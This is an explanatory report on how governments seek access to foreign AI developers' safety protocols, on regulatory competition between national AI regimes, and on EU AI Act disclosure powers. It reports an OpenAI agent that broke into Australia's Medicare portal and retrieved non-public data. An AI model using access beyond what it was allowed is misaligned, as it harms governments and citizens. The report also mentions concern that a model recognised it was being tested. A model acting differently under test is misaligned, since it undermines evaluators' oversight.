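# Competition between national AI regimes and foreign demands for access to AI safety protocols

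## What governments want from foreign AI developers

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. People use these models almost everywhere, and a model's errors, or a criminal's use of it, can do damage in countries that had no part in building it. Governments in those countries have begun to ask how foreign developers test their models, what limits they put on them and what has already gone wrong. Developers grant some of these requests and refuse others, and sometimes a developer's own government obstructs disclosure.

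Most of what these governments ask for is part of a developer's safety protocol, the documents and methods it uses to assess and limit a model's dangers.

### What a safety protocol contains

The safety framework is a written policy in which the developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and commits to certain steps if a model has them. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has set an early-warning threshold for models that can automate AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. One reason outsiders ask for more than the framework is that careful readers can disagree about whether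 a model has crossed a published threshold.

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The method matters as much as the score, because someone who sees only the score can miss reasons to doubt it. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo also raised the concern that the model might have recognised it was being tested.

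Safeguards are measures that keep a model from doing harm. A common one is a classifier, a separate program that scores each request and answer and blocks those that look dangerous. A developer can disclose its safeguards in very different levels of detail. It can list them, give the score at which the classifier blocks and how often it errs, or hand over the classifier and the hostile prompts it used to train the model to refuse.

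In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent an incident report to an Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives its text. One of OpenAI's models had found a way to run commands on a government server without a password. It had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but OpenAI had found no evidence that it reached patients' records.

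### Levels of access

Published documents are the least revealing level of access. They show what the developer says it tested and found. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that this is insufficient because public information rarely includes the precise test conditions and seldom lets a reader judge whether the result holds more widely or whether the company softened a bad finding.

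Confidential documents let outside reviewers check a developer's public claims. For its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR read both the public and private versions and a large amount of other unpublished data. But a developer may share very little confidentially. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

Outsiders with access through an interface can run their own tests by sending the model prompts and studying its answers, and sometimes also the reasoning it writes out first. This is called black-box access, because the tester sees nothing of the model's inner workings. Testing before the public launch (pre-release testing) can reveal a dangerous capability while the developer can still hold the model back. Time is often short. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5,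 while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. Even with more time, when a model refuses a question about nerve agents, the tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its developer trained it to refuse.

Using a model with its safeguards removed helps to tell these apart. The developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse, and switches off the classifiers. The tester then learns roughly what a criminal could get out of the model after getting past its safeguards. But the tester also has an unprotected model, and Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use it for a cyberattack.

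Internal access covers both the model's workings and the company's. The simplest benefit of access to the model is that testers can calculate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear. A language model writes piece by piece and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If a particular harmful answer comes up once in 100,000 attempts, a tester who can only read answers must generate about 100,000 to expect to see it once, while a tester who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely it is directly. With deeper access, testers can inspect and alter the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer, or train the model further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

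Internal access to a company means access to its staff, records and computing budgets. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR used internal data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which outsiders could not determine by prompting a released model.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most revealing thing a developer can hand over. Whoever has them can run the model without its developer, remove the safeguards and keep the model permanently. But they add little for a tester who already has full access to the model's internals, which a developer can provide through an interface or on its own premises while keeping the weights on its servers. Weights also don't include most of the safety protocol. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba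 publishes the weights of models in its Qwen family, but downloading them doesn't show what Alibaba tested or found.

Auditors still have to place some trust in the developer. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

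### Who holds the information, and how a foreign government can ask

Private companies own most safety protocols. States hold a smaller part, made up of classified test methods and classified thresholds for deciding which models get special scrutiny. Much of the state's knowledge is held by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Australia has an institute inside its industry department. A foreign government that wants something from these companies or states can apply its own law to the company, ask the company's home government, or reach a voluntary arrangement.

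The European Union has chosen to seek access through law. Under its AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can request documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, even when the developer is foreign. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of global revenue or 15 million euros, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*. How well this approach works depends on how much the company wants to do business in that market.

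Foreign governments can lawfully obtain information that a developer's home government has classified only by asking that government. They may also need to ask it for other information if it restricts what its companies can share. The US federal government oversees its developers mainly through agreements and national-security powers. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of models that meet a classified threshold, before any other partner sees them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects less to the preview than to criteria that no outsider can see. Later that month, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at a G7 summit soon afterwards but, according to RUSI, did not discuss the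 order.

Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers to let AISI test their models. In spring 2026, AISI had hands-on access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, when apparently no EU government or company did. Around that time, OpenAI offered vetted European defenders the use of a cybersecurity model. News reports call both arrangements "access", but only AISI was given a model in order to examine it. Neither arrangement by itself entitles a government to the developer's internal documents.

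Since August 2023, China has required companies whose public generative AI services can sway opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, a foreign institute can test those models without permission. It would still need the cooperation of the company or the Chinese government to see the developer's internal test results.

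### Why governments ask

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) was working on a request to research medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics body. Then it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

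OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing a vast number of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff noticed the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

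OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. It named four agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the immediate implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

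The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) then reviewed the affair. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* gives the basic reason for governments to seek information from developers. Developers have the best view of their models' capabilities, behaviour and emerging risks, so a government that does not develop the models itself depends on what developers tell it. PM&C judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

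ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that Australia now plans a regulator and a duty to notify the government rapidly of incidents, including behaviour that conflicts with a developer's intentions. The email came 83 days after the breach, and for up to 54 of those days OpenAI may not have known what had happened. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not shorten the time before discovery, which depends on how closely the developer watches its own training runs. Tests of OpenAI's public models would probably have missed the problem too, since the agent lacked their safeguards. The planned regulator could also penalise companies that do not allow independent checks of their models. Because this breach involved a model still inside the company, it matters whether those checks will cover such models.

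Governments also ask for access to a model so they can protect their own systems from other people's use of it. In April 2026 Germany's central bank warned that European governments needed to request access to Mythos to protect their financial institutions from cyberattacks. Several American banks were already getting access.

A government may also want more than safety. PM&C recommended encouraging frontier companies to set up research in Australia to "maximise leverage" with them, and exploring secondments and technical placements in the companies. A seconded official may learn how a developer catches a misbehaving agent, but may also pick up tacit knowledge, which people gain by working together and can't fully write down. Some of that knowledge may concern how to build better models. A suspicious developer or home government can't easily separate what the official learns about safety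 from what the official learns about building models.

### Why developers and their governments refuse

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for refusing access, and safety evidence often contains them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the evaluator's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But Anthropic decided what counted as sensitive, and a reader in Canberra or Brussels cannot tell how much of the redaction was necessary. Technical access can also reveal secrets, because a skilled tester can work out details of a model's size and architecture from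 the probabilities it assigns to words.

Some safety information could itself help someone cause harm. The transcript of a biology evaluation may contain details about specific pathogens, and an attacker who knows a classifier's threshold can tell what it won't flag. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with reading rooms on their own premises, expiring accounts, logs of everything a visitor opens, and non-disclosure agreements. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

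These comparisons are persuasive for a private auditor but weaker for a foreign state, which may have its own intelligence service and AI companies. A non-disclosure agreement is also hard to enforce against a state.

According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator and could use what its staff find in a case against them. Giving Washington early access looks more attractive to them, since being a trusted partner can help them win government contracts. The home government can bargain with access to the leading models, but that access loses its bargaining value once everybody has it. Developers can bargain with it too. When OpenAI made its offer to European defenders in May 2026, a Commission spokesperson said that talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage".

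## How national AI rules push against each other

A government that regulates AI developers has to consider what other governments require. If its rules cost much more to follow than a neighbouring country's, companies may invest there. If the neighbour's rules are weak, models allowed there may still harm the first country's people. Scholars call this regulatory competition. It affects access to safety protocols because every duty to test a model or show officials the results is a cost to developers that a government can add or drop.

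### Why a government might relax its rules

The usual worry is a race to the bottom, in which governments undercut one another until all of them have weaker rules than they would have chosen together. A game with two countries shows how this can happen even though neither wants it. Each country chooses strict or lax rules, and they compete for AI investment worth 4 (all numbers are illustrative). They split the investment equally if their rules match, and the lax country gets all of it if they differ. Strict rules also prevent harm worth 1 in the country that adopts them.

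| | Country B strict | Country B lax |
|---|---|---|
| Country A strict | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Country A lax | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If country B has strict AI rules, country A gets a payoff of 3 by being strict too and 4 by relaxing its rules. If B is lax, A gets 1 by staying strict and 2 by relaxing. Whatever B does, A does better by relaxing. B faces the same choice, so both relax and get 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had stayed strict. Neither can fix this alone, because a country that tightens its rules while the other stays lax drops to 1. They could agree to be strict, but each would still gain by breaking the agreement, so each would want to check what the other actually requires of its companies.

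The temptation to relax rules grows when harm crosses borders. If half the harm from a country's lax rules falls on the other country, A gets 4.5 by relaxing alone, because it bears only half the damage, and B gets 0.5 despite its strict rules. If both relax, they still get 2 each, since each exports half its harm and imports half of the other's. Relaxing is now worth 1.5 to a country, up from 1. The strict country also can no longer protect itself with its own rules, so it has a reason to seek influence over the other country's rules, or at least to see its test results. Australia was roughly in this position when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal.

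A large market can reverse the result. In the earlier case, where harm stays at home, suppose A demands strict testing of every model offered to its people, wherever the developer is based. If no developer is willing to give up A's customers, moving to B saves nothing and investment stays at 2 in each country. A then gets 3 with strict rules and 2 with lax ones, so it has no reason to relax its rules.

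### What a company does when the EU regulates

Whether a large market has this power depends on how companies respond. Legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, which can happen because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) breaks a company's decision into whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU version everywhere or keep a separate one for Europe.

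Take a company that earns 20 in the EU before it pays for compliance. Following the EU rule there costs 6. Following it in the rest of the world as well costs another 3, and keeping two versions of the product costs 5. These numbers are illustrative too, and they leave out the company's profit elsewhere, which is the same in every case. One global version brings in 20 − 6 − 3 = 11. A separate EU version brings in 20 − 6 − 5 = 9, and withdrawal brings in nothing, so the company sells one version everywhere. Changing a single number can change the decision:

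| What changes | One global version | Separate EU version | Withdrawal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 9 | 0 | Global |
| Keeping two versions costs 2 instead of 5 | 11 | 12 | 0 | Separate |
| Following the rule elsewhere costs 7 instead of 3 | 7 | 9 | 0 | Separate |
| EU profit is 8 instead of 20 | −1 | −3 | 0 | Withdrawal |
| EU compliance costs 18 instead of 6 | −1 | −3 | 0 | Withdrawal |

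EU profit and EU compliance cost largely determine whether the company stays in the EU. They do not affect its choice between one version and two, because it earns the 20 and pays the 6 either way. That choice depends only on how the 3 compares with the 5. A large market can therefore make foreign companies obey EU rules inside the EU without making them follow those rules elsewhere. Market size does help indirectly, because a company that makes a larger share of its sales in Europe has less business elsewhere for the rule to burden.

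Companies have responded to EU rules in three ways. Apple moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Some American firms redesigned only their European services to comply with EU technology rules, according to the Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026). Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note that Meta and Apple, citing legal uncertainty, delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe.

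Whether an AI rule spreads abroad depends largely on what it requires. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that EU rules could spread through general models on which others build products if compliance required fundamental changes to the model, because a company would otherwise have to split development early and maintain two versions. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argued that providers can easily tailor AI applications to different markets, which removes a main condition for the Brussels effect. Both can be right, because Siegmann and Anderljung were discussing models, while Crum was mostly discussing products built on them. A test that a developer runs before release covers the same model everywhere, so extending it abroad costs almost nothing. Providers can easily label AI-generated pictures in the EU and leave the labels off in the US.

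A developer that reports confidentially to the EU's AI Office does the safety work once. People everywhere may get a safer model, but only the AI Office receives the report. The Brussels effect can therefore spread safety practice without giving the Australian or Japanese government any of the evidence behind it.

*Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study of what nearly 3,000 companies disclose about their use of AI, provides the broadest figures on whether companies outside Europe take up the AI Act. About 44% of the companies publicise an AI strategy, but only 13% claim to follow a formal governance framework, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Of that 13%, 53% name the AI Act, and 47% of the companies naming it are headquartered outside the EU, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping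 company rules* (2026). American companies make up 35% of those non-EU companies.

Of the 2,973 companies in the sample, about 386 claim a framework, about 205 of those name the AI Act, and about 96 of those, or 3% of the sample, are based outside the EU. The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems are used in the EU, so some of the 96 may simply be preparing to obey the law there, although Hajdari describes them as having no legal obligation to follow it. Evidence of a Brussels effect would have to come from what they do for customers outside the EU, which a list of companies that mention the Act doesn't show. Practice also lags well behind stated policy. Thomson Reuters reports from the same study that 72% of companies don't assess their AI's impact.

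The study covers companies in all kinds of business, so it provides little evidence about the few that build frontier models. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice, which the Foundation attributes to their wish to keep access to the European market. That explains why they stay and comply in Europe but leaves open what they do elsewhere.

### What many countries' rules could add up to

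Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold put these choices into a larger model in *AI regulation* (2025), an article in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*. In each country, the government decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government either enforces harder or tolerates the evasion. A company can still leave the country after that. Meanwhile, governments compete for investment, and companies play them off against one another. The model has four possible global outcomes.

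Countries may keep separate regimes and tolerate some evasion. This can work well when compliance is cheap and companies save little by selling the same product everywhere. If the differences become too expensive, governments may harmonise their rules through treaties or recognise each other's approvals. Competition authorities moved partway towards this in merger review, because one country's veto could stop a worldwide deal. A powerful jurisdiction may also impose its rules unilaterally by regulating early and strictly, which leads companies to apply those rules everywhere. This is known as the Brussels effect. If countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost, the market fragments, and companies have to build separate products or abandon some countries.

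If rules are harmonised, a government that wants safety information about a model might rely on another country's review. With separate regimes, it has to make its own request. Under fragmentation, it may have nothing to ask about because the developer no longer sells there.

Lancieri and colleagues expected what they call strategic fragmentation, in which countries insist on control where it matters most to them, such as over computing infrastructure or training data, and cooperate selectively, probably within groups of allies. They thought worldwide harmonisation and a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. If the same companies capture several governments, weak rules can spread without any government trying to draw investment away from another, although from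 outside the result looks just like a race to the bottom.

Crum proposed a more favorable account of EU influence, called experimentalist governance. Because nobody yet knows which AI rules work, each jurisdiction tries its own, watches the others and copies what seems useful. In this account, the EU learns from other jurisdictions as much as they learn from it. Crum's main evidence is the AI Act, which contains few precise standards. Companies largely assess their own high-risk systems, internationally connected standards bodies fill in the technical detail, and industry helps write the code of practice for general-purpose models. Regulators impose large fines only after a long exchange with the company. Because the law leaves so much open, other jurisdictions would find it hard to copy whole, and the EU can easily revise it.

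The actions of other legislatures fit Crum's account better than a strong Brussels effect. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis, identifies Peru as the stand-out imitator. Peru has two AI laws that echo the EU's, but its means of oversight are weak. The commentary found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Many more countries had copied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

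Crum's account is weaker for frontier models. Only a handful of companies build them, whereas Crum expected the AI market to be less concentrated than the market for internet platforms. Governments also can't learn from one another's experiments unless they can see the results. When evaluations stay confidential between a developer and one regulator, other regulators can copy the text of a rule but can't tell whether it made any model safer.

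### Why the EU postponed its rules

Both the race-to-the-bottom and experimentalist accounts predict that a government will revise its rules after looking at other countries. They differ on whether it does so because it fears losing investment or because it has learned that a rule doesn't work. The EU's recent changes to the AI Act are the largest test so far, and the reasons for them are in dispute.

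The Act puts special duties on high-risk AI systems, which are those used in sensitive fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive fields and a year later for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also gave providers already on the market four more months to mark AI-generated content. But it also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The postponement doesn't cover the chapter on general-purpose models, which gives the AI Office its power to question frontier developers.

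The official reason is that the standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities that would apply them. Perugini, in *Europe's regulatory double bind* (2026), accepts that this has a factual basis. The Commission originally asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. By June 2026 it had listed none of their AI standards in the EU's Official Journal, the step that lets companies rely on a standard to show compliance. Few of the bodies that would certify products had official approval, and certification can take nine months to two years.

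Perugini doubts that this was the only reason. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Commission had proposed the delay after large technology companies objected. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, for "90 percent of issues" in US–EU cooperation on AI. Some member states and parts of the Commission also wanted looser rules. Perugini concludes that public sources don't show how much the pressure mattered.

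According to the dates Perugini gives, neither Lutnick's remark nor Helberg's can have prompted the proposed delay, although both may have helped it pass. Euronews reported Lutnick's remark five days after Reuters reported the proposal, and Helberg spoke the following spring. But American pressure began before either statement. Crum described it in August 2025, when the Commission was already considering a pause and European companies were also asking for one.

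Late standards would probably have justified some delay even without foreign pressure, since companies can't easily prove they meet requirements nobody has spelled out yet. But that doesn't show the EU would have chosen such a long delay on its own. The end of 2027 will be a better test, because if the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones again, late standards can't be the reason.

EU policymakers also wanted to compete for investment. They hoped that lighter rules would help close the gap with the United States, according to *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) by Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank. From 2013 to 2024, private investors put about $471 billion into AI in the United States and around $50 billion in the EU. Bruegel thinks the policymakers are mistaken. Europe's share of worldwide spending on high-tech research had already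 fallen from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013, before the GDPR applied and long before the AI Act. Bruegel attributes the gap more to finance, energy prices and Europe's old specialisation in products such as cars than to regulation.

The two-country game assumes that investment moves to the country with laxer rules, which Bruegel disputes. If Bruegel is right, a country gets a payoff of 3 from strict rules and 2 from lax ones, so relaxing them is a mistake. But a race to the bottom can still start if governments wrongly believe that relaxing their rules will attract investment.

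### Tariffs as a price on strict rules

The United States has also threatened Europe with trade penalties over its technology rules. In June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). On 21 July, Foo (2026) reported in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* that 25 members of Congress had asked Trump to act against the EU's technology rules and suggested trade investigations.

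Two days later the Commission fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and restricting how app developers could point users to cheaper offers. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced an investigation in reply, which CBS News covers in *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. The investigation would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs in response to foreign practices that burden American business.

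Tariffs can hurt people who have nothing to do with the dispute. Yan Guangpu, an anti-dumping specialist, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* (冯, 2026) that European exporters outside technology might suffer most. This gives a government new opponents at home, because a winemaker, for example, now has a reason to want platform rules softened.

A tariff threat can also remove the protection that a large market gave country A in the game, where A got 3 from strict rules and 2 from lax ones. If B answers A's strict rules with a tariff that lowers A's payoff by more than 1, A does better to relax them, even though no company would have moved. This is coercion rather than a race to the bottom, because A isn't trying to attract companies, but it can still leave both countries with weaker rules.

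There is little evidence so far that tariffs have weakened AI safety rules. The threats in June and July concerned taxes and competition law. The EU fined Google under the law that Helberg had singled out, in the same week that it published the postponement of the AI Act. If the EU were simply yielding to Washington, it would probably have been lenient with Google first. The fine doesn't rule out influence, however, because the Commission may have given way on one law so that it could enforce another. A clearer sign of influence would be a tariff threat aimed at the AI Office's requests to frontier developers, followed by the withdrawal of those requests.

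### American states and the federal government

The same contest exists within the United States, between the states and the federal government. The Trump administration has tried both to deregulate AI and to stop states from regulating it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, an executive order threatened to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), the order led states including Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow legislation.

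California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI. California requires frontier developers to disclose their safety practices. New York adds incident reports and an oversight office, and Illinois, whose law was signed in July 2026, adds independent third-party audits. The three laws share definitions and core duties, and the GW centre thinks the states coordinated them. It expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as companies did with the GDPR. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would turn the states' approach into federal law and override other state rules.

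The two-country game does not predict this outcome. California has more of the AI industry to lose than any other state, yet it regulated. Its market is large, so a developer that moved to Texas would still want Californian customers. Illinois had an easier decision, since few frontier developers work there and most of the cost of its audits falls on companies elsewhere. The three states show that competition between governments can also make rules stricter. Those rules may not last, because a federal law could still replace them with something weaker. The laws are also too new to tell whether developers have moved any work to avoid them.

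In addition to these binding laws, companies made voluntary promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, so the voluntary audits should come first. From then on, a company that drops its auditor will be breaking Illinois law as well as its promise under the accord.

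Even voluntary audits are a move towards more scrutiny for a government that had worked to remove AI rules, which is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Companies could also cite the accord as proof that binding laws are unnecessary. Neither the accord nor the state laws by themselves give foreign governments a right to read an auditor's findings, although any government, including Australia's, can read what California requires developers to publish.

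### China's strict rules

China is the usual counterexample to the idea that strict rules drive an AI industry away. According to Bruegel, China tightly controls what chatbots may say, limits sending data abroad and issues frequent new decrees that leave companies unsure what will come next. Yet in March 2026, Bruegel cited an estimate that China's best models were only two months behind America's.

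The comparison has limits. Chinese developers have a huge home market, and censorship rules shielded local companies from some foreign rivals by helping to drive out Google and Meta. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have done under lighter rules. Strict rules can also target different things. ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, notes that China requires providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content, while the EU bans social scoring and obliges providers of high-risk systems to guard against biased training data. A country can be strict about political speech and lax about testing for dangerous capabilities, or the reverse, and a single scale from lax to strict, like the one in the two-country game, can't show that difference.

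Companies are also less likely to choose to apply Chinese rules outside China than European rules outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expected little "Beijing effect" because many companies have already paid to make separate products for China and have no reason to sell those versions elsewhere.

China and the United States compete for followers more directly. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) compares the AI plans that the two governments published within three days of each other in July 2025. The United States proposes to export complete AI systems, from hardware to applications, to countries that join an American alliance. China offers to share technology and proposes a leading role in setting AI standards for the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. This rivalry gives countries that buy their AI from abroad some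 bargaining power, which they could use to ask either for test results or for cheaper chips and models.

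## How the European Union compels foreign developers to disclose

Under the AI Act, the EU can demand test results from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whereas a country that bargains for them gets only what a developer or its government agrees to give. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, because the EU postponed other duties but not these.

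The Commission acts through the AI Office, and its powers increase in stages. Developers must hand over some documents without being asked. The Commission can then request more information, test the model, order changes and fine the developer.

### What developers have to document and report

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to record certain facts about it and provide them to authorities or to companies that build on the model. The developer also needs a copyright policy and has to publish a summary of the model's training data. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these duties and heavier ones for models that could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. Examples include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.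 As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 spells them out. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta did not (Euronews, 2026). A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show another way that it meets them.

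Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer gives the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The developer also provides a model report, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report describes the model, its evaluations and safeguards, and the developer's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The developer may redact the report only where national-security law requires it, so a home government can keep evidence from the AI Office by ordering secrecy.

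The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as injury to people's health. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI had documented its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August. A five-day limit would have required a report by about 17 August, but Australia received one on 10 September.

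Each framework must also state who in the company is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how companies should divide these responsibilities. Knowing who holds each one helps EU regulators decide whom to question at a foreign company. The Commission reserves the right to interview employees during investigations, according to Fortune (2026).

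### Requests for information

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documents a developer has to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to assess the developer's compliance. A request has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a deadline. If the developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the developer risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A developer can also be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

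Before asking for access to a model, the AI Office may also start what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which it can ask the developer about internal testing, safeguards and other procedures. A developer may prefer to answer questions this way, since good answers could spare it an evaluation.

### Access to the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out two grounds on which the AI Office can test a model, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The first is that the information the office has requested is not enough to judge compliance. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the office. Only the first ground requires the office to have already requested information, so it could test a model without doing so if a risk were worrying enough.

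The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, contains the detailed rules. When the Commission demands access, its decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a time limit. It may also set minimum standards for how quickly the model responds and how many requests it can handle. These standards affect how long it takes to find rare behaviour. If a model gives an average of one harmful answer in 100,000, a tester would need about 28 hours to collect that many answers at one a second, but more than two months at one a minute.

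The decision may demand any of these forms of access:

- an interface
- internal access
- source code, which China and Russia have also demanded from foreign software companies
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model

Access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. Anthropic agreed to give METR's evaluators employee-like access. The Commission can require comparable access to a model without the developer's agreement, provided that access suits the purpose of the evaluation.

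The regulation doesn't specify where an evaluator would use the weights. The Commission could let its experts examine them on the developer's servers or demand a copy, and the two options would carry very different risks of theft. Experts with full access to the model's internals on those servers would rarely need a copy.

The Commission may also require the developer to stop logging the Commission's use of the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train the model to pass them. But developers also use logs to notice when someone with access is copying something. Charnock and colleagues counted logs among the protections that make deep access manageable, so this power removes a safeguard when access may be deepest.

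### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It normally chooses them through an open call with published criteria, and it can keep a standing list of people who have qualified. It may also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or choose experts under the EU's procurement rules.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission checks whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It also considers the expert's earlier appointments and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security. These requirements may leave few candidates, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that build them. Under the regulation, the Commission must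 consider contracts with developers, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert.

### Orders and fines

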